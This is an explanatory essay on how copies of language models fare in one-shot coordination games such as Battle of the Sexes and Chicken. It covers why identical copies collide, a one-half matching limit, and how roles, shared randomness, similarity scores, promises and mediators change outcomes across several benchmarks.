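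Double insistence is the more plausible reading of the low abstract scores. A model that coordinates with its copy in 11% of games must be either insisting or conceding about 94% of the time. Most of the low scorers also defect in nearly every abstract prisoner's dilemma, and it would be odd for a model to protect its own payoff there but concede in almost every Battle of the Sexes. The argument is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, whose copies both defected in only about 30% and 50% of the abstract prisoner's dilemmas, respectively.

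One would also expect a player who treats the opponent's choice as a coin toss to insist in Battle of the Sexes. Such a player swerves in Chicken when the payoff for a crash is low enough, as Claude 4.5 Opus does when the game is presented without a story.

Seven of the models scored 14% or lower, which is fewer matches than they would get by randomising at the rates of the mixed equilibrium. The payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, so, compared with a mismatch, a player gains at most ten times as much from matching on their favourite as from matching on the other option. At that ratio, each player would insist 10 times in 11 and the pair would match in about 17% of games. Less lopsided payoffs would produce more matches, up to nearly 50%. As in Chicken, these models might still have calculated the equilibrium and then named the likelier action, which in this game is always to insist.

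A story can change the result by giving both sides a reason to prefer the same option. Suppose two regulators must adopt one accident-reporting form and each prefers its own, but hospitals in both countries already use one of the forms. The regulator whose form is less common has a reason to concede, and the other can expect it to. A payoff table would show only that each regulator prefers its own form.

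If each story either determined which option both copies chose or left them to play as they do in the abstract condition, Opus's matching rate of 71% would mean that about two in three stories determined the choice. This estimate is rough because a story could also make a model more yielding in general without favouring either option. GPT-5 Nano, however, matched less often with a story than without one, perhaps because the stories strengthen whichever role it already tends to take.

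### The odd case of Llama 3.2 3B

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the set, instead rose from 37% with stories to 94% without them. Counting every match, it coordinated in about 97% of the abstract games, but its results in the other five games suggest that, as in Chicken, it was picking the same listed option every time.

The model's copies always defected in the abstract prisoner's dilemma and always matched in plain coordination. Both took the safe option in about 99% of Stag Hunt games, and no game of Chicken ended with exactly one of them swerving. This is what would happen if both copies always gave the same answer. Giving the same answer always works in Battle of the Sexes, where the players need to pick the same option, but never produces an equilibrium in Chicken, where they need to pick different ones.

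The clearest sign is in the No Conflict games, where both copies of Llama 3.2 3B chose the better action every time with stories and never without them. The instructions for writing these games made option 1 the better one, so without stories the model was probably answering B. The few mismatches in Battle of the Sexes may come from the four games that failed the check on payoff order, which leave 137 of 141, or 97%.

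This is an inference from the scores, since Cobben and colleagues don't discuss the case, but it fits other research on labels. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models put too much probability on the action called A, even when the experimenters changed the order of the options. The bias shrank considerably when the prompt spelled out the model's beliefs about its opponent. If the inference is right, Llama 3.2 3B has the opposite preference, for B, though we can't tell from Cobben and colleagues' games whether the letter or its position is responsible.

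### Whether matching on a cue is a skill

Llama 3.2 3B's 94% would be the best Battle of the Sexes result in the benchmark, but it is hard to call it skill. Using an arbitrary cue is still a legitimate way to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve coordination problems by choosing whatever stands out to everyone involved, which game theorists call a *focal point*. If both players expect each other to choose the first option, choosing it is a good solution.

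Some models reason this way. In one of Cobben and colleagues' plain coordination stories, two hospitals had to choose between systems called Alpha and Beta. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose Alpha, reasoning that it came first in both the alphabet and the text, and that the other hospital's manager faced the same problem and would probably notice this too.

A fair test of skill is whether a model uses the cue only when it helps. Claude 4.5 Opus matched in 99% of the abstract coordination games and chose the better action in every abstract No Conflict game, so it wasn't just repeating a letter. Llama 3.2 3B fails this test. But Opus shows little skill by this standard in the abstract Battle of the Sexes, where both copies would have earned more by following the letter than they did by insisting.

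The cue may not work outside the experiment, because two companies' agents may well receive the same options in different orders. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options in their plain coordination stories, with payoffs shown, matching fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, close to a coin toss, while GPT-5.1 lost only 3 points. They didn't repeat the test on Battle of the Sexes, so some of the 47% average may also depend on the order in which each story mentions the options.

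Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that longer reasoning doesn't end the habit. They gave models 28 multiple-choice questions on which the players only had to agree, and shuffled the answers between runs. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first answer in its list. Shuffling makes the first answer differ between players, so picking it no longer helps them agree. Raising the model's reasoning level didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse.

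Matching on the content of a story seems more useful, because both parties can see the same facts however a prompt presents them. Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the facts help to decide who should yield. Two players at different places on a board must each assign several disks to themselves or the other player, without talking. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Each disk is in effect a small Battle of the Sexes, because a player most wants to get the disk, next prefers that the other player get it, and does worst if both claim it or both give it away.

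An obvious rule in this game is to give each disk to the nearer player. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of university students, and it performed about as well as a program that followed the rule exactly. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about the same for itself, but its human partners averaged 19 points instead of 32. The larger model, at least, can concede when the players' positions make it clear who should get the disk.

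*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rotated the action labels so that models could not score well by relying on a fixed position, and told each model that it was playing a copy of itself. On a scale where −1 is the worst result, 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is the best, the small open model Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly 0.5. With two options, −0.88 would mean matching in only about 6% of games, even less often than Opus did in the abstract condition. GPT-5.6 Luna's score shows that copies of a recent model can do better than the equilibrium without relying on a fixed position.

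### Deference or prediction

A model that concedes may be deferring, meaning it would give way whatever the other side did. Or it may be predicting that the other side will insist, which makes conceding the self-interested choice. Both motives produce the same answer in a single game.

In Affonso's version, conceding has the higher expected payoff once the other player is more than 59% likely to insist. That threshold depends on the payoffs, and would rise to 74% if the favourite were worth 20. A model that concedes because it predicts the other player will insist should therefore insist more often as its favourite becomes more valuable, provided its prediction stays the same, whereas a deferential model would go on conceding. Telling the model what the other player will do would separate the two motives more directly, because a predicting model would insist if it learned that the other player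 was going to concede.

GPT-5.2 is the most interesting candidate for deference, since it swerves in nearly every Chicken story and probably leans towards conceding in Battle of the Sexes. But in both games it could instead be predicting that its opponent won't give way, which would make swerving and conceding its best replies. That prediction would be roughly right about most of the other models in the benchmark, but wrong about a copy of itself.

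There is some evidence that older models neither defer to their partners nor predict them well. In the repeated games run by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 did badly with partners who often chose the option worth fewer points to GPT-4. A model that deferred or predicted well should have matched their choice.

Predicting the other player's move doesn't necessarily help when both players do it. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) guided four models through a textbook analysis. For each of its actions, the model worked out the opponent's best reply and its own resulting payoff. It then found its best reply to each of the opponent's actions and combined the results into a strategy.

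In this version of Battle of the Sexes, Alice gets 2 and Bob 1 if both go to the opera, and the payoffs are reversed if both go to the football. If Alice assumes that Bob will respond to her choice by joining her, she should insist on the opera, which earns her 2 rather than 1. But Bob can't see her choice, and by the same reasoning he should insist on the football. Alice's best reply to Bob is to go wherever he goes, which doesn't settle which event she should choose.

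| Model | Matches in 10 games, unguided | Matches in 10 games, guided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6 | 4 |
| o1 | 5 | 5 |
| All four | 16 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

With only ten games per model, the differences between rows mean little. The totals are close to the 44% that the mixed equilibrium predicts for these payoffs, but they are also consistent with players choosing between the two options with equal probability. They show no sign that the guidance helped.

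With the same guidance, the four models reached the better equilibrium in every game of Stag Hunt. Without it, they reached that equilibrium in zero to four of their ten games. Both players in Stag Hunt prefer the same equilibrium, so they choose it if they calculate correctly. In Battle of the Sexes, players who do the calculation find two equilibria and have no reason to choose the same one.

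## Why two copies of the same model collide

Two copies of a careful reasoner can fail at Battle of the Sexes in a way that more careful reasoning doesn't fix. Suppose both copies see equivalent situations, choose independently and follow the same policy, which is the rule that turns a prompt into a probability for each action. Any argument that leads one copy to insist on its preferred option, or to concede, will lead the other to do the same, so they will choose different options.

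### The one-half limit

If each copy insists with probability *q*, the two match with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never above one half. Without randomness, *q* is 0 or 1 and the copies never match. The average match rate over many stories can't exceed one half either, even if *q* varies between stories, because the limit holds for each story. If a pair reliably matches more often than that, at least one of the three assumptions must be false.

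In Chicken, the limit applies to games where exactly one player swerves, but copies can also both swerve, which is safer. If each goes straight with probability *q*, they crash with probability *q*². With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, each copy averages −10*q*², so the best shared policy is never to go straight. Even if winning were worth 2 instead of 1, the best shared policy would be to go straight only 1 time in 22.

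Battle of the Sexes has no such alternative. With Affonso's payoffs, each copy averages 17*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 4.25. That is barely more than the 4.1 they would average in the mixed equilibrium, and half the 8.5 they could average by following a coin flip they both see.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a more general limit. When *N* agents choose independently among *K* options with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose differently is at most (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*)…(1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*). For two agents, the limit is one half with two options and seven eighths with eight. For three agents and three options, it is two ninths. The limit depends only on the number of agents and options, so a better model or a different prompt can't raise it as long as all the agents share the same probabilities.

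*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces the problem to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical processors without names can't break symmetry deterministically.

### How copies come to differ

Independence is the safest of the three assumptions. Cobben and colleagues query the model separately for each side, and neither query contains anything about the other side's answer. Any agreement beyond the limit must therefore come from the copies' prompts.

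The copies' situations are often not equivalent. In Cobben and colleagues' benchmark, each side reads its own account of about 310 words, and the details can differ. The payoffs are exact mirror images in only 85% of the games. In the Battle of the Sexes stories, copies of Claude 4.5 Opus matched 71% of the time, which is above the limit, so differences between the sides or between the options must explain the result.

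Even a bare payoff table lists one player and one option first. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open-weight models play 50 rounds of Battle of the Sexes, in which player A preferred the opera and player B the football. Each player saw the table from its own side. When the models answered without reasoning first, three of the four coordinated with their own copies in nearly every round, almost always by choosing the opera. Pairs of different models also tended to settle on player A's favourite, whichever model was player A.

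The opera was also the first option listed, so player B may have been deferring to player A, or both players may have picked the first option. Whichever cue they used, it had less effect when the models reasoned step by step. Player B began to hold out for the football, and coordination got worse for three of the four models. These pairs also saw the results of earlier rounds and could have kept repeating a single lucky match, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about one-shot play.

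Sampling can also make two copies choose differently. A language model usually generates text with some randomness, controlled by a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely next word, while at higher temperatures the same prompt can produce different answers. But this randomness is already part of *q*, so it can raise a pair's rate of matching from zero to at most half.

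Sampling often adds little randomness. Cobben and colleagues ran most models at temperature 1, yet repeated runs of a story usually had the same outcome. Battle of the Sexes was less predictable, which helps explain why so many models came close to one half in that game.

### Copies that know they face a copy

In Sinishaw and colleagues' benchmark, thirteen models were told that their opponent was running the same model. Eleven were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers. Each copy received a payoff table and instructions to maximise its own reward, then stated a probability for each action. The games had two to ten actions, except Battle of the Sexes, which had at most five.

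The score compares the pair's combined payoff, *a*, with the combined payoff at equilibrium, *N*. If a game has several symmetric equilibria, *N* comes from the worst of them. The best combined payoff is *O* and the worst is *W*. A pair that does at least as well as equilibrium scores (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*), and a pair that does worse scores (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*). A score of 0.5 is halfway from equilibrium to the best outcome, and −0.5 is halfway to the worst.

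Besides Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, Sinishaw and colleagues included a plain anti-coordination game in which both players gain by choosing different actions.

| Game | Open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-coordination | Several below −0.5, including Gemma 3 12B | 0.86 or higher |
| Chicken | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 | 0.86 or higher |
| Battle of the Sexes | Mixed, with Gemma 4 e4B at −0.88 | Between 0.47 and 0.60 |

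Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best combined payoff in five of the seven kinds of game that Sinishaw and colleagues scored, and it was also strongly positive in Chicken.

Gemma 3 12B had the highest Chicken score of the open-weight models, 0.76, but scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination. Both results could come from two copies making the same cautious choice. This works well in Chicken, where mutual swerving is often the best outcome for the pair, but badly in anti-coordination, which rewards only different choices. A high Chicken score is therefore weak evidence that one copy yielded to the other.

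The high scores in the other two games are harder to explain if the copies had no way to tell themselves apart. Sinishaw and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a Battle of the Sexes that pays 3 to the player whose favourite they both choose, 2 to the other, and nothing for a mismatch. The players' combined payoff is 2.4 in the mixed equilibrium and 5 at best. Copies that can't tell themselves apart match at most half the time, for an average total of 2.5. That is 0.1 above the equilibrium, out of a possible gain of 2.6, so their score can't exceed about 0.04. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.47, which in this game would mean matching about 72% of the time.

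The gap is wider still in anti-coordination. With two actions and equal rewards for either way of differing, the mixed equilibrium already reaches the one-half limit, so indistinguishable copies can't score above 0. A score of 0.86 would mean choosing differently in 93% of games. (Larger games can have looser limits, for instance if Battle of the Sexes has a middle option that both players rank second.)

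The copies must have been using some difference between them, most likely the player number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents have no "player index to break the tie", yet they query the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. They don't print the full prompts, so it is unclear whether the model reads its number in words or works it out from which payoffs are its own. Either way, a copy only has to follow the rule that Player 1 gets its favourite, as happens in their illustration, where both copies choose A and receive 3 and 2.

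Option order could also have helped the copies coordinate in Battle of the Sexes, even though Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels. If both copies saw the same rotation, they would match by always picking the first option. The same habit would make them collide in anti-coordination, so GPT-5.6 Luna's high score in that game is the better evidence that it used the player numbers.

The benchmark is probably best understood as a test of whether a model finds and uses the difference between the players. GPT-5.6 Luna often does, but Gemma 4 e4B had the same information in Battle of the Sexes and came close to the worst possible result. Every model knew it was facing a copy, so we can't tell from the scores how much this knowledge helped or hurt.

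### Mixing models

If copies collide because they share a policy, pairing different models should help in games that require players to take opposite roles. Cobben and colleagues' cross-play results fit this prediction. The table gives the average change, from self-play to cross-play, in the share of games that reach the highest combined payoff.

| Game | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −12.8 |
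| Plain coordination | −7.5 |
| Stag Hunt | −6.7 |
| Chicken | −0.9 |
| No Conflict | 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | +5.9 |

Battle of the Sexes is the only game that improves, and the gain is over 20 points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano.

If two models ignore every cue and insist with probabilities *q* and *r*, they match each other with probability *q*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*). This is higher than the average of their two self-play rates by exactly (*q* − *r*)², so mixing them can't lower the average matching rate, and it helps most when one always insists and the other always yields. A difference of 25 percentage points in how often they insist would raise matching by about 6 points, which is close to the average gain.

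The formula doesn't apply when models use details of the story to coordinate. Claude 4.5 Opus matches other models 9 percentage points less often than it matches itself, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 10 points less often. Two copies of Opus presumably use the same detail in the same way to decide who should yield, while a different model may not use it. Both Claude models still match others in 55% to 60% of games, so other models seem to use some of the same details.

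In Chicken, the same algebra predicts that mixing will produce more games in which exactly one player swerves. But the score doesn't improve, because it mostly rewards mutual swerving.

Cobben and colleagues reconstructed these pairings from the self-play runs instead of having the models play each other. This is legitimate because the prompts contain nothing about the opponent, but the results can't show how a model would behave if it knew its opponent was a different model.

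Using different models helps in Battle of the Sexes, but it also lowers scores in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and plain coordination.

### Roles that agents don't use

A more direct fix is to give the copies different roles. Yuan and colleagues tested this in DivvyBench, an environment where two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B have to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, within ten steps. The copies act at the same time and can't exchange messages. A target counts only if exactly one copy selects it in the competitive version, and only if both do in the cooperative version.

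With identical prompts at temperature 0, the agents never completed a competitive episode on the table of balls. Calling one agent the Leader and the other the Follower made no difference. Both chose the most obvious ball and collided, then revised their choices in the same way and collided again.

The labels worked once the prompt explained what to do with them. In their Theory of Scene method, Yuan and colleagues instruct each agent to work out whether the targets need to be shared or divided, and then to take its role's part of the division. The next table shows the share of competitive episodes the agents completed across three settings when these instructions stayed fixed and only what distinguished the agents changed.

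| What distinguishes the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| The names A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| The labels Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A single difference between the prompts was enough, provided the agents had a rule for using it. Randomness was a poor substitute, because even agents that randomised perfectly would clear all eight targets in four steps only 27% of the time (7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2). However, the ten-step budget allows for some collisions.

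Asking the agents to predict each other was less reliable than giving them a rule. When prompted to predict their teammate's next choice and respond to it, they completed 73% of competitive episodes. Their predictions were right more than 90% of the time in the cooperative version but only about 30% in the competitive one. If each copy expects the other to take the red ball and therefore switches to the blue one, both predictions are wrong and the copies collide on blue. In Battle of the Sexes, two copies that each expect the other to insist will both concede.

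Yuan and colleagues also showed one agent the targets in reverse order. With a standard prompt to reason and then act, success rose from 41% to 95% in the competitive task, where agents need to choose different targets, but fell from 97% to zero in the cooperative task, where they need to choose the same one. Each agent was apparently still choosing the first target on its own list. Different list orders can therefore keep copies from colliding, but in Battle of the Sexes, where both players need to choose the same option, they would lead copies that always pick the first option to choose different ones.

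DivvyBench is easier than Chicken or Battle of the Sexes partly because its agents share a goal, so the Follower loses nothing by taking the second ball. In Battle of the Sexes, a rule that favours the Leader gives the Follower the smaller payoff every time, and a Follower told to maximise its own reward may not accept that. But conceding is its best reply if it expects the Leader to insist, so self-interested players can still follow the rule once each expects the other to. DivvyBench also lets agents recover from collisions, unlike one-shot games.

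Agents with clearly different roles can still use them inconsistently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, but the rules don't specify which animal it stands for. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5.

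Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. Other models called their choice the natural one but didn't choose consistently. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but this fell to about 5% when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. Instead, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the signal. GPT-5.2 seems to have assumed that its copy would understand its convention, even though it didn't have one. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since it made some models remove the wall more often and others less.

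### Randomness and shared signals

The table compares ways for two copies to break the symmetry.

| What the copies have | Highest chance that exactly one yields | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness and no cue | 0% | Nothing |
| Private randomness | 50% | A way to choose at random |
| Random numbers that they show each other | Nearly 100% | One exchange of messages |
| Different roles | 100% | The same rule for using the roles |
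| An outside signal that both can see | 100% | Someone to provide it and, in Chicken, a way to tell the copies apart |

Private randomness would greatly help a stubborn pair in Battle of the Sexes. Copies that each insist on their preferred option 94% of the time match in about 11% of games, but they would match in 50% if each tossed its own coin. In Chicken, private randomness would usually make a cautious pair worse off, because two copies that always swerve never crash, while two that toss coins crash in a quarter of games.

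Telling a model to be random may not be enough. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) describes agents that have no names or memory and all receive the same kind of query. The paper reports that describing the desired amount of randomness in words did not produce it, and the models kept giving the best option. The agents did better when they could choose to roll a die whose odds they set themselves. In a group of 81, conflicts fell to zero, and the agents then stopped rolling.

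Randomness is far more useful when both players can see the result. Patil and colleagues trained agents, which were not language models, on a game that rewards two players only for choosing different actions. Agents without shared random numbers succeeded about half the time. When each agent drew a random number and could see the other's, they always succeeded, because the ranking gave them different roles. With numbers of ten binary digits, two agents would tie in only one game in 1,024. Two copies in Battle of the Sexes could use the same method by agreeing that the copy with the higher number gets its favourite outcome. But they would first need to exchange one message and have the same rule for interpreting it. A coin toss by a third party, or a mediator who tells each side what to do, makes that exchange unnecessary.

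If the copies meet more than once, they can also learn from their collisions. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed identical agents in a ring and asked them to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. With only two colours and an odd number of agents, at least one clash was unavoidable. Agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano kept changing colour together and made almost no progress. Those running on OpenAI's o3 learned to wait a turn to see whether a neighbour would move first.

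Reasoning accounts for only part of this success, because in the smallest ring, agents that chose at random came nearly as close to the best result as o3 did, with 69% against 73% on Parsaee and colleagues' scale. Waiting also requires a second round. In a small additional test, each agent had an ID number, and GPT-5.1 proposed a rule that could work in a single round. If all the agents clashed, the one with the smallest number would switch and the others would stay put.

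## What changes when a model is told about the other side

Most of the prompts described so far give a model the rules of the game but nothing about its opponent. Some researchers have added information about how similarly the other side reasons, what it has promised to do, or what a mediator recommends. In Chicken, similarity scores made most models swerve every time, while promises to swerve led to more crashes.

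### Similarity scores in Chicken

Kundu and colleagues asked models to state a probability for each action in Chicken. In some prompts they told the model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They explained in the prompt that this meant how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They added that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that both saw the same information.

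The wording of the prompt took several attempts. In an earlier version, models were told only that they were X% similar to their opponent. Some interpreted this as similarity in style or values. Others interpreted it as a correlation between the two answers, or as both answers coming from the same probability distribution.

Five models played Chicken: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. Without a similarity score, most swerved about 90% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. When given almost any score, they usually swerved every time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 swerved only 70% to 90% of the time at scores below 80%. At a score of 0%, Gemini 3 Flash swerved 70% of the time and Gemma 4 31B always went straight.

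Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers per model at each score. If each answer put all its weight on one action, an average of 70% would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so Claude's results may not differ from the usual 90%. Gemma's result is harder to attribute to chance, because an average of 0% means none of the ten answers put any weight on swerving.

A high score can improve results only slightly in this game, because copies that swerve 90% of the time already rarely crash. A score of 0% could worsen them much more. Two players who both responded as Gemma did would each go straight, expecting the other to swerve, so they would crash every time and get −10 each.

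### The 9% threshold

Many of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested interpreted the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. If the other player copies my move with probability *b* and otherwise swerves, going straight gets me −10 with probability *b* and 1 with probability 1 − *b*, an average of 1 − 11*b*. Swerving gets me 0, because the other player then swerves either way. Going straight is therefore better only when *b* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

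The lowest score above zero in the experiment was 10%. A player who reasoned this way would go straight at 0% and swerve at every other score, which matches Gemma's behaviour. But the threshold depends on what the other player does when it doesn't copy.

| If the other player doesn't copy, it | Average from going straight | Average from swerving | Going straight is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves | 1 − 11*b* | 0 | Below 9% similarity |
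| Does the opposite | 1 − 11*b* | −(1 − *b*) | Below 17% similarity |
| Plays the mixed equilibrium | −0.1 − 9.9*b* | −0.1(1 − *b*) | Never, with a tie at 0% |

A player who expected the other side to make the opposite move would still go straight at a similarity score of 10%, and Kundu and colleagues report no model that switched to going straight at that score. In the prisoner's dilemma, models most often assumed that a player who didn't copy them would play its own rational strategy. In Chicken, that strategy could be the mixed equilibrium, in which case any similarity above zero is a reason to swerve. This may be why a score as low as 10% had an effect.

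These calculations compare only two definite moves. Kundu and colleagues also developed a formal theory in which players can make small changes to their probabilities of choosing each move. A shared strategy is stable if neither player would gain by changing it when the other has probability *b* of making the same change.

Suppose both players always swerve, and one considers going straight with a small probability *e*. The other adopts the same plan with probability *b*. If both adopt it, they still randomise separately, so they crash with probability only *e*². The first player's average gain is *e*(1 − *b*) − 10*be*², which is positive for a small enough *e* whenever *b* is below 100%. Always swerving is therefore stable only if each player is certain to make the same change as the other.

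At lower similarity, the stable probability of going straight is (1 − *b*) / (10(1 + *b*)). This is 10% with no similarity, 8.2% at a score of 10%, and 3.3% at a score of 50%. Models that stopped going straight at a score of 10% were more cautious than this theory predicts. They may have compared only the two definite moves, or the extra sentence may have made them think harder about the crash.

### Why philosophers dispute this reasoning

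The players choose at the same time, so neither can influence the other's move. Evidential decision theory still lets a player treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, and swerving doesn't cause the other player to swerve. Kundu and colleagues leave open which theory an ideally rational player should follow, but acknowledge that their formal theory requires some evidential reasoning.

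The models' reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma reflects this dispute. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Most of the others cooperated once the score was high enough, usually for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues found that the models rarely appealed to the players' combined payoff in their written reasoning.

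Chicken is harder for a causal reasoner because the best move depends on what the other player does. If it decides to swerve and expects a similar player to do the same, it would do better to go straight. If it decides to go straight, it should expect a crash, so it would do better to swerve. The only plan it has no reason to abandon is to go straight 10% of the time, so a high similarity score should not change how it plays.

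GPT-5.4 mini ignored the scores in the prisoner's dilemma, but Kundu and colleagues don't list it among the exceptions in Chicken, so it may have started swerving more there. If it did, evidential reasoning is an unlikely cause. This hints that the scores may also affect choices in some other way, but there were only ten answers per score.

Similarity scores can influence models even when the scores carry no information. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls assigned to each agent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the score rose. The experiment did not include Chicken, but Gemma's behaviour at 0% suggests that a meaningless low score could be dangerous in that game.

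### Why similarity doesn't settle who concedes

Kundu and colleagues did not test Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky. Their theory covers games that stay the same when the players swap places, and they note that it doesn't fit this definition. The same kind of calculation still shows why similarity wouldn't help.

With Affonso's payoffs, suppose that the other player makes the same choice as me with probability *b*, and otherwise insists 59% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. We each get 0 if we both insist or both concede, so insisting and conceding both earn me an average of 4.1(1 − *b*). A higher similarity lowers both averages equally and gives me no reason to prefer either choice.

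If the players instead took similarity to mean that they would pick the same option, each would choose its own favourite and their choices would not match.

Telling two models that they are exact copies therefore doesn't remove the one-half limit. The models that exceeded it in Sinishaw and colleagues' tests also had player numbers.

### Promises to swerve

Cobben and colleagues added a short passage to their stories to test two kinds of promise on six models. Both kinds backfired in Chicken. In the message condition, the other party has privately said what it intends to do. In the contract condition, it has signed a binding agreement, with independent monitoring and substantial penalties for breaking it.

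| What the model reads about the other party | Games that end in a crash |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| It has said that it will swerve | 26% |
| It has signed a contract to swerve | 38% |

The reason is in the prompt templates, where Cobben and colleagues fill in the promised action from the outcome with the highest Nash social welfare (the product of the two players' gains over their worst payoffs). In nearly all the Chicken stories, that outcome is both players swerving, so each player is told that the other will swerve, but not that it has made the same promise itself.

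Going straight is the best reply to a driver who will swerve. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, it is also the better reply to a driver who has promised to swerve, as long as the chance of a broken promise is below 10%. When both drivers promise to swerve, both have this reason to go straight, so they crash. A contract is more credible than a message, which would explain why contracts led to more crashes.

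These results also help explain why models swerve when they know nothing about the other side. A model deferring out of habit would have kept swerving after the promise, and so would a model choosing the highest combined payoff, at least in nearly all the stories. Many recommendations changed once the danger seemed to have gone, which suggests that the models had been swerving out of caution about the crash. But the crash rates are averages over six models, and some models may have kept swerving for other reasons.

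### A flaw in the test or a real hazard

The contract result mostly reflects the experiment's design. If both sides had really signed binding contracts to swerve, they would both swerve or pay the penalties, and each would normally know what it had signed. The 38% crash rate is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen if two companies exchanged contracts.

A contract signed by only one side could help. If one driver must swerve and the other knows this, the second goes straight and they reach a pure equilibrium. In a pair that crashed, each model gave advice that would have been right if the other side alone had committed. Cobben and colleagues in effect gave both sides the same cue for breaking the symmetry, and the two cues cancelled out.

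The result for messages is more worrying, because messages aren't binding. Two parties could each promise to swerve to calm the other, then both drive straight to take advantage of the other's promise. Incomplete information could lead to the same result, for example if a company's lawyers promised restraint without telling the agent that makes the decision. An attacker could also forge reassuring messages to both sides.

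A fairer test would tell each model about both promises. Cobben and colleagues' penalty condition comes close: both parties have signed the contract, and the model reads that its own side faces a penalty if it doesn't take the specified action. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, any penalty above 1 makes swerving the best reply to a driver who swerves. All five of Cobben and colleagues' interventions raised the average score across the six games. Contracts produced the smallest gain, 3 points, but the average doesn't show the crashes in Chicken separately.

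Some evidence suggests that messages help when both sides write them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play ten-round games, including a snowdrift game with payoffs ordered as in Chicken. Before each round, both agents wrote a one-sentence message without seeing the other's, then read both before choosing. Across the study's four games, messages increased the share of rounds in which both players chose the first action by 26 to 30 percentage points. In snowdrift, that action is swerving.

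Part of this improvement came because messages stopped two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, from changing their action almost every round. In snowdrift without messages, most pairs of copies changed together, so they crashed every other round. With Lorè and colleagues' payoffs, each player in such a pair averages 1.5 per round, compared with 3 if both always swerve. Messages may have helped mainly by making the models' choices steadier, so this result does not show how exchanging promises would affect one-shot Chicken.

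### Mediators and traffic lights

A traffic light breaks the symmetry without any promises. Suppose it shows one driver green and the other red, and each driver gets green half the time. Neither gains by disobeying, because the driver with a red light expects the other to go and the driver with a green light expects the other to stop. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, each driver averages 0, the same as if both always swerved, but in that case either driver could gain by going straight.

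This is an example of a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions at random, with probabilities that both players know, and privately tells each player its own action. The arrangement is an equilibrium if neither player gains by disobeying while the other obeys.

A mediator can also tell both drivers to swerve in some games, say 80%. In the other 20%, it tells one driver to go straight and the other to swerve, choosing each driver equally often. A driver told to swerve then knows there is a one-in-nine chance that the other was told to go straight. Swerving has an average payoff of −0.11 and going straight −0.22, so the driver obeys.

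If the mediator told both drivers to swerve in 90% of games, then for a driver told to swerve, the chance that the other was going straight would fall to about 5%. Going straight would then average 0.42, so the driver would disobey. With these payoffs, the mediator can tell both to swerve in at most 9 games out of 11, or 82%. Both swerve about as often in the mixed equilibrium (81%), but with the mediator they never crash.

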